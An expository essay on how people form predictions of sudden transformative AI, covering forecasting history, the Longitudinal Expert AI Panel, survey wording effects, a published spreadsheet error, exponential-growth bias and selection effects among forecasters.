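# The sociology and psychology of predictions of sudden transformative AI

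## What is being predicted, and how far the predictions differ

Predictions of sudden transformative AI are forecasts that artificial intelligence will remake society within a short time, a change that people usually compare with the industrial revolution. Some forecasters expect an end to disease and poverty, others expect human extinction, and many well-informed people expect neither. Psychologists try to explain how a person comes to hold such a forecast. They study which past cases come to mind, how a question's wording affects the answer, and which temperaments tend towards hope or alarm. Sociologists study patterns across people, including who makes public predictions, whom forecasters trust, what employers and colleagues reward, and why a predicted date becomes popular in one group but not in another.

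Explaining why somebody holds a belief is a different task from judging whether it is true. A forecaster who takes a date from friends may be right where another, reasoning alone from good data, is wrong.

### The terms and where they come from

Writers on the subject often switch between four terms without distinguishing them. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because AGI is defined by its abilities rather than its effects on society, it might not be transformative if laws, costs or habit held it back, and a system well short of AGI might still change a great deal. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI ability that comes from AI systems improving AI. The *singularity* is the supposed point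 at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast that nobody can foresee what follows.

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. The argument leaves open how long each round of improvement takes and whether each improvement is harder to find than the last, and much of the later dispute about suddenness is over those two questions.

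Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term "singularity" its present meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had already been making similar forecasts for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come through AI, computer networks that "wake up", people working so closely with computers that they would count as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s and a runaway increase in intelligence never to start.

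The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the two dates the public knows best, 2029 for human-level machines and 2045 for the singularity. According to CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, Kurzweil bases his predictions on exponential growth in computing power and expects humans and computers to merge, a hope that some scholars of religion compare to older promises of salvation.

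### Date, speed and valence

A prediction of transformative AI can cover when the change will come, how sudden it will be once it starts, and whether it will be good or bad (its *valence*). People in the field call a forecast of the date a *timeline*, whether it gives a single year or a spread of probabilities over many years. A person's view on one of these questions doesn't commit them to a view on the others, and prominent people have held most of the combinations.

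Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicts that transformative AI will come soon and do good. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists him among the company heads who had predicted AGI within five years, and he has said that AI may one day help to cure all disease. Sam Altman of OpenAI is on the same list, but he expects a milder, more gradual transition. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" (quoted on the reference site Longterm Wiki) and described a change that arrives bit by bit and that people absorb as it comes.

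The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects transformative AI to arrive soon and go badly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027 and then speed up its own development. They think companies are "not on track" to align such a system, meaning to make it pursue the aims its makers intend.

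The philosopher Nick Bostrom has held that superintelligence could arrive late but suddenly. In a passage reproduced in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the transcript of a talk, he argued that getting from present machines to human-level AI looks much harder than getting from there to superintelligence. Others expect no great change of any kind. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, foresees at most a modest gain in productivity.

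Valence is the easiest of the three to separate from the rest, because the same person can consider both good and bad outcomes possible. Kokotajlo and his co-authors first finished a grim ending to their scenario, in which the race between developers continues, and then added a more hopeful one, in which developers slow down, "starting from roughly the same premises". (They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.) Vinge called himself a technological optimist and listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. Good wrote that his machine would be the last invention people need to make only "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

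Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from the early 2010s with separate questions about how quickly machines would go beyond human-level ability and whether the outcome would be good or bad. For the first question, respondents had to assume that machines had already reached roughly the human level. They then gave the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among the hundred most-cited AI authors they were 5% and 50%, and among people at a conference on AGI they were 15% and 90%. So even when assuming human-level AI, most respondents doubted that machines would greatly surpass humans within two years, and the conference group doubted it least.

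People can agree on what AI will be able to do, and when, and still disagree about how much it will matter, a difference that the three headings do not quite capture. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' disagreement about AI's effect on the economy came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

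### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Remarks by famous people give little idea of how opinion is distributed, so researchers have turned to surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061, in a 2018 report, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. Such surveys reach mostly different people each time, so it is hard to tell how far individual researchers changed their minds.

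The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is meant to avoid this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to survey them every month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists, and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

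The institute sought the experts whom a government would be most likely to consult. It drew on lists of top-cited authors, contributors to leading AI models, and the staff of think tanks, and twelve of those who joined had appeared on *TIME* magazine's list of the most influential people in AI. Panelists take much more care over their answers than respondents to most surveys do. Each survey has five or six questions, and panelists give written reasons for their numbers. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it and the median superforecaster 90. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy under a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe.

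Its weakness is that the experts who responded were not representative of the institute's original list. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has long taken an interest in the risks of AI, made up 14% of the list but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the list but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can only correct for traits that were measured. If people who enjoy thinking about AI's future were also more likely to join, reweighting would not correct for that.

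### What the panel expects, and who disagrees

In its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI. To qualify, a system must be on the market and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, measured against human performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. A footnote in the institute's summary defines the standard more loosely, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panelists forecast whether, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists, and if so in what year, rather than forecasting its arrival directly.

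In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the probability at 80%. If it does happen, the median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a slightly earlier year, 2047.

The 2050 figure is easy to misquote because it is conditional on AGI arriving this century, and so leaves out the one-in-five chance that it does not. With that chance included, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats two medians as if they were one person's answers.

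The same survey asked panelists to spread their probability over a ten-level scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. For AI in 2040, the experts on average gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. These add up to a 35% chance of something close to transformative AI, whereas the AGI answers imply only about 20% by 2039. The comparison needs some caution, because averages run higher than medians when a minority gives very high answers. Still, a fair number of panelists seem to expect AI to transform society before they would agree to call it AGI.

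The institute had asked the panel this question nine months earlier. Among participants who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of the participants ended within one level of their first answer.

In November 2026, six months after that survey, the AI Futures Project published an update in which every author forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Differences in definition explain little of the gap between these forecasts and 2050. Beating top experts is, if anything, a higher bar than beating the 90th percentile, and LEAP's conditions about price, sale and agreement among panelists might add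 a few years, but hardly twenty. Timing explains some of the gap, since the group moved its dates after seeing new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. But even before then, its most bullish author had given a 50% chance that AI would reach the researcher milestone before 2029.

Experts on the panel also disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues separated this disagreement from each expert's own uncertainty in the first three surveys, and found that it made up 51% of the total variation. A median of 2050 therefore summarises many quite different forecasts, each with wide margins.

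Other monthly LEAP surveys have covered speed and valence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the fourth survey dealt with AI that improves AI development, the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth, which included a question about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. Predictions about harm differ at least as widely as predictions about dates. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' figure for an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050. It also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, estimates a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If that is a fair report of what Amodei meant, he gives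 a worse event about twelve times the probability that the experts give a catastrophe.

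## How people arrive at a date

AI forecasts can differ by decades partly because nobody has had practice at making them. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. Human-level AI has never existed, and someone who forecasts it may wait decades to learn how good the forecast was.

Psychologists have studied which kinds of task experts do well at, and Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, applied their results to AI. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with the long-term risks of AI. They summarised the research in ten contrasts:

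| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is hard to predict |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
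| they get feedback | they get none |
| they can analyse the matter objectively | they have only subjective analysis |
| the problem breaks down into parts | it does not |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Armstrong and Sotala thought AI forecasters clearly met only one of the conditions for good expert judgement, which is that people expect them to make some errors. They considered feedback one of the most important conditions, and AI forecasters get almost none. Forecasters also don't agree on how to break the problem down. One starts from the price of computing power and another from a list of things machines can't yet do, so neither can easily check the other's reasoning.

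Forecasters can do better by building a model, splitting the question up or making interim predictions. In many fields, a simple formula based on experts' own criteria predicts better than their unaided judgement. Armstrong and Sotala found that some AI forecasters used such methods but surprisingly many did not. Forecasters have had a little more feedback since 2012. LEAP's panelists, for instance, also forecast benchmark scores a few months ahead, though skill over a few months may not carry over to a few decades.

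### Trends, analogies and hunches

Published predictions rest on different kinds of reasoning. Some forecasters build a model of causes. Others extend a trend without explaining it, as people do with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Others take an "outside view", in which they choose a set of past cases that they think AI belongs with (a reference class) and expect AI to follow the same course. Many just consult their own feelings or cite an authority. Kurzweil combines several of these methods. Armstrong and Sotala describe how he puts biological evolution, technology and computing into one class and projects it forward using Moore's law, and they say the main evidence for the result is his own expertise.

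One common argument starts with an estimate of the brain's computing power. The forecaster extends the trend in computer speed until it reaches that level, and gives that year as the date of AI. This only estimates when the hardware will be ready. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish work that needs just effort and money, which project managers can often schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea. Mathematicians seldom say when somebody will prove a famous conjecture, because they know how hard it is to predict a new idea. Anyone who argues from hardware therefore has to show that AI needs no new ideas, and the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's collection often left that step out.

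One suggested test of a trend or an analogy is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the pattern would have survived. Armstrong tried this on Moore's law and on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who dates the next economic revolution from the timing of earlier ones. Moore's law seemed to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. Hanson's model conflicted with many plausible beliefs about history, such as the belief that the industrial revolution depended partly on luck. This doesn't refute the model, but people who accept it may not have noticed that they have to give up those beliefs.

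### Two theories about motive

Some theories of AI forecasting concern the forecasters' motives. Armstrong and Sotala tested two of them using 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had collected from literature published since 1950. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. For a collection of expert opinions, he used the median expert's date. When people had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he left their dates unchanged. He also had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

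This makes the predictions comparable but discards everything people said about how sure they were. It also gives a survey of many experts the same weight as one journalist's guess. The collection probably leans toward early dates because, as MIRI later pointed out, people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to predict it in public.

The *Maes-Garreau law* holds that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, came up with it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

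That is not much more than chance would give. If the gaps between predicted AI and death were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, a ten-year window would catch about 17% of them, or nine predictions out of 55. So the law fails as Kelly stated it. A looser version might still be true, in which people hope to live to see AI and shift their dates a little earlier as they age. Testing that would require comparing older and younger predictors, because counting near misses can't settle it.

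The other theory is that forecasters always predict AI in about twenty years. A prediction of twenty years makes current work on AI sound worthwhile, and the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The share was 34% (21 of 62) for predictions they classed as expert and 39% (13 of 33) for those they classed as non-expert. That classification later turned out to be wrong, but the error doesn't affect the combined figure.

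The cluster is real, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions fall outside it, and it doesn't establish the motive. Predicting the same wait year after year isn't always a mistake, either. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any one year, and learns nothing new, will give even odds of AI within twenty years in 1970, in 1990 and in 2010, and those forecasts are consistent with one another. Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern as the rest. But 15 is a very small sample, and it couldn't include any long-range predictions, because their dates were still in the future.

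A repeated survey is a better test because it asks the same question each time. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. If AI were always twenty years away, the predicted year should have moved later by about as many years as had passed between surveys. Instead it went from 2061 to 2060 and then to 2047, so the wait shrank from about 45 years to under 40 and then to 24. A wait of 24 years falls inside the old band, as does LEAP's median of 2050, so a believer in the pattern could argue that researchers' predictions now fit it. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is much too early to fit.

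### A spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet. Grace leads AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of AI researchers, and had been using the same data for other work.

The published spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. It had eight columns for how the person reached the prediction, including one labelled "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, that label covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. It would not cover an expert who had built a model. The label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matches the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the paper.

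As a result, Kurzweil, I. J. Good and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec each counted as an expert in one entry and a non-expert in another. These repeats made up only a little over a tenth of the data, but other classifications were odd too. For example, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Sotala had coded the data one way, but after a misunderstanding between the co-authors, the paper treated it as meaning something else. Sotala adds that Grace could catch the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had made their data public.

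This collection therefore doesn't support the claim that experts and non-experts predict alike. The test of the Maes-Garreau law is unaffected because it didn't use the faulty column. The cluster around twenty years also remains. When Armstrong counted the predictions again by profession, every group except a miscellaneous one still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though AGI researchers chose such dates twice as often as other AI researchers.

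The mistaken comparison accidentally showed that predictions resting only on authority look much like predictions with other kinds of support. Grace didn't find this surprising, because the same person often gives reasons on one occasion and not on another, and Kurzweil's date changes little whether or not he mentions hardware trends. The result would also fit the explanation that people choose a date first and find arguments for it afterwards, but the categories are too muddled to tell whether they do.

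### How the wording moves the answer

The date people report for AI's arrival depends heavily on how they are asked. The best evidence comes from a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the questions, so the groups were alike on average, and large differences between their answers should come from differences in the questions.

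One version of the question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both versions included instructions to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The forecast probability reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

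Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Both years were calculated this way, so neither is the median of what people wrote down.

A gap of 69 years is strange, because occupations consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the gap has been more than sixty years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they mention some differences between the questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And people asked about all occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job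 that would be among the last to go. Somebody who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all occupations.

The date also depends on whether people are asked for a number of years or a probability. The researchers gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked how likely AI was to arrive within each. For the task question, the 50% point was 17 years away in the group asked for years and 34 years away in the group asked for probabilities.

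Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers, before any curve-fitting, and the medians make the problem plain:

| What machines must be able to do | Years until a 50% chance, when asked for years | Chance within 20 years, when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

In the top row, people asked for a number of years gave AI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while people asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance by then, and their median didn't reach 50% until 40 years. The gap is wider across rows. The typical researcher gives a 50% chance within 20 years when asked about tasks and for a number of years, but a 10% chance within 50 years when asked about occupations and for a probability. This may be partly because someone who must name a year has to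 picture AI arriving and then say when, whereas someone who must give a probability can answer that it probably won't.

Writers who take a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, which is the earlier of the two, and the seventh gave both. Adamczewski instead pools the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Other ways of combining the answers give other dates, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that taking medians, as this calculation does, improves on taking averages. The researchers also disagreed widely. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski grants that purists might call expert opinion on this question "undefined or unstable",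 which seems a fair description.

The first weakness Grace lists in *FAQ*, her defence of the survey's methods, is that "experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable". She argues that they are still worth collecting because governments have to act on guesses about AI anyway, and because informed guesses from thousands of people are better than the unstated guesses of a few.

Changes over time are easier to trust than the dates themselves, provided the wording of the question stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% point moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Respondents who had to give probabilities gave later dates, but even they put human-level performance on tasks 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both kinds of respondent together in 2022. So researchers do seem to have changed their minds that year, even if the 2047 date itself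 is doubtful. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round under a headline that includes "sooner than we thought".

One experiment found that wording had an even larger effect on estimates of the probability of disaster. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes the experiment, which the institute published in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered with a 1-in-X chance after seeing examples such as the odds of dying by lightning. Grace doubts that this undermines the AI researchers' answers about extinction. She knows of only one study that has found the effect, and she points out that someone who had a tiny probability in mind and felt obliged to enter a whole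 number would probably write 0% or 1%, which makes 5% hard to explain.

### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

Bouchard's main target was a question in LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, that described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and beats any human software engineer. The third scenario lies between them.

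The institute asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. In the original report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario, but the institute hadn't asked panelists how likely each scenario was.

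A predicted share of votes is a different thing from a probability. Bouchard compares it to an election forecast: a candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the consequences with an example, which is easy to adapt. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to vote "rapid" even if it doesn't. On average, the share of "rapid" votes she should expect is

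0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

So her honest answer to the question is 36%, although her own probability is 23%. A published answer of 23% could come from panelists with very different beliefs. A panelist with the same view of her colleagues would give that answer if she thought rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. If she thought nobody would vote "rapid" unless it really happened, she would give it if her probability were about 26%.

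Her best answer depends on the scoring rule. The institute penalises the square of the error, so her best answer is the average, 36%. If it penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case. Probably few panelists worked this out during a long survey. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had misread it. Some answers are therefore probably predicted vote shares and others plain probabilities, and nobody can tell how many are of each kind.

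By early December 2025, about three weeks after publishing the report, the institute had corrected the wording without changing the figures. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project, now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

The institute asked such an awkward question because it wants to score its panelists, and people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, told titotal that the question also helps with a panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened, since it asks for a forecast of everyone else's opinion. He added that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so the error weakens them little. The blogger accepted that this was one question out of 18, but thought it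 the closest the survey came to asking whether AI will transform the world soon. The suggested fix was to ask panelists directly for their own probabilities and to add separate questions about the panel's votes for scoring.

The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other complaint, that the slow scenario may have led panelists to adjust their expectations upwards. It was the lowest option, yet it already included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists had the opposite reaction and thought the slow scenario had already come true.

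In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel a question about AGI that also depends on what panelists will say. Panelists gave the probability that a majority would say AGI had arrived, rather than the share who would, so the institute can score their answers as probabilities. A panelist's answer can still differ from her own probability of AGI, because she might expect AGI to arrive but doubt that most of her colleagues would recognise it.

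### Underestimating growth

Another difficulty for forecasters who extend a trend is that people are bad at imagining growth that compounds. Psychologists call this *exponential-growth bias*. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people numbers or graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Often about two-thirds of the participants gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

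In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before. Someone who notices that the last step added 93, and keeps adding 93, will get to 613 after five more steps, but the correct answer is over 20,000.

If AI ability compounds, the tendency to underestimate compounding growth would make people's dates too late. A direct test would measure how badly each person underestimates a growing series and check whether the worst underestimators give the latest dates for AI. The surveys of AI researchers did not measure this, but the 2023 survey allows an indirect comparison. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting those answers forward at a constant speed gave a median of 19 years to go. Most researchers (60%) also said progress had been faster in the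 second half of their time in the area, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Allowing for that acceleration would shorten the 19 years. Yet when the survey asked directly about machines outperforming people at every task, researchers gave it a 50% chance of happening within 24 years.

Underestimating growth would produce this result, but there are also explanations that involve no mistake. The last part of the distance might be the hardest, and machines should take longer to master every task than to master those in one researcher's area.

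LEAP's survey in the spring of 2026 contains a similar puzzle. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long they would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But when asked when AI would reach eight hours, the median expert gave even odds of 2030 or earlier. Superforecasters, who expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, said 2028. Panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. They may also have imagined the growth as closer to a straight line, or answered differently because they were asked for a date rather than a length.

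## Who expects it soon, and who expects it to go well

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades, and so can the forecaster's line of work. One comparison uses the collection of public predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed. Researchers at AI Impacts dropped duplicates, survey averages and predictions that one person had repeated within ten years. They also added a few missing ones, which left 65, and sorted the forecasters by profession. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives each group's median date for predictions made since 2000, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the size of each group:

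| Group | People | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

A person's date here is the first year by which they seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. The date depends partly on what they happened to be discussing. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, though they may expect it much sooner.

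Six futurists and six others are too few to say much about either group. The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is a bit more solid, because for almost any date this century, the share expecting AI by then was at least 20 percentage points higher among AGI researchers. But people made these predictions over at least 12 years, and AI Impacts didn't check whether the gap arose because the AGI researchers made theirs earlier. Someone who predicted AI in thirty years would have given a date 11 years earlier in 2001 than in 2012. AI Impacts also mentions a Future of Humanity Institute survey in which computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar dates.

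Under the looser version of the Maes-Garreau law, older forecasters should predict shorter waits. In the same data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. The sample is too small to rule out a weak tendency, but it gives the law no support.

Forecasts also vary with where researchers studied. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, those with a first degree from Asia put even odds on machines outperforming people at every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a first degree from North America. Grace and colleagues found a significant gap in the same direction in 2022 and 2023.

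### How selection alone could produce a gap

Groups can differ like this even when nobody reasons badly. AI Impacts points out that if forecasters are unbiased but noisy, and only the most optimistic enter a field, opinion inside the field will lean towards optimism. An invented example illustrates how large the effect could be.

Suppose that people's guesses about AGI follow a normal distribution centred on 2060, with a standard deviation of 20 years, and that 2060 is the best estimate the evidence allows. Some people guess too early and others too late, but on average they get it right. Now suppose that people go into AGI research only if they guess a date before 2050, since otherwise they would rather work on something that will pay off sooner. That cut-off is half a standard deviation below the mean, so about 31% of people enter. Their average guess is

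2060 − 20 × φ(−0.5)/Φ(−0.5) = 2060 − 20 × 0.352/0.309 ≈ 2037,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off and Φ is the area to its left. People who stay out average about 2070. Anyone who surveyed both groups would find a gap of 33 years, and might well put it down to the insiders' expertise.

The entrants' guesses also vary less than those of people in general, with a standard deviation of about 10 years rather than 20, so the field looks more certain as well as more optimistic.

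Real selection is probably much weaker. If people who guess a date before 2050 are only twice as likely to enter as others, entrants' average guess is about 2055, just five years early. How much of the real gap comes from selection therefore depends on how strongly beliefs about timing affect career choice, which a survey of people already in the field can't measure. The same applies to sceptics. If most people who write books about AI hype already thought it was hype, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

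The rival explanation is that insiders know more. They see results before publication and have a better idea of which methods are still improving, so their earlier dates might be more accurate. Both explanations can be partly true.

Researchers would need to know when the gap opens to tell whether selection or knowledge causes it. If selection causes it, future AGI researchers should already give earlier dates than their classmates as students, before they have learned anything special. If knowledge causes it, they should start out much like their classmates and give earlier dates as they learn. Asking a few thousand students for their dates before they choose a field, and again every few years, would help a lot in telling the two explanations apart.

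Such a study wouldn't settle the matter, because newcomers also pick up beliefs from their colleagues, which would look the same as learning. Scoring insiders and outsiders on forecasts that come due soon would help. If insiders know more, they should be more accurate, whereas in the invented example they are too early on average. Researchers could also show outsiders what insiders have seen and measure how far the outsiders' predicted dates move.

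Neither explanation fits the regional gap well. The researchers from Asia and North America had published at the same venues and presumably read many of the same papers. Selection could produce the gap if expecting an early date draws people into AI more strongly in Asia than in North America, but that is a guess.

### Who speaks and who answers

Selection also occurs when forecasters decide whether to speak publicly. People with a surprising date or a cause to promote have more reason to do so. AI Impacts checked for this effect by comparing seven surveys with public statements from roughly similar people. The survey median was later than the statement median in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and two years earlier in one. In the other three, it fell within the range suggested by the statements. AI Impacts estimates the overall difference at about a decade, but warns that the groups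 were only roughly matched.

The true difference could be larger. Survey respondents are usually asked for the year in which they think AI becomes more likely than not, whereas someone making a public statement may mention a later year because the conversation was about that year. Some of the people making statements therefore expected AI earlier than their recorded date.

Surveys have their own selection problem, because many people don't reply. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of AI researchers and found that most were similar. This check is useful, but it only covers traits that researchers can look up for people who didn't reply, which excludes their opinions about AGI.

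### Staff and the public, on the same questions

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a large difference in what the two groups expected by 2030. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, adds that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

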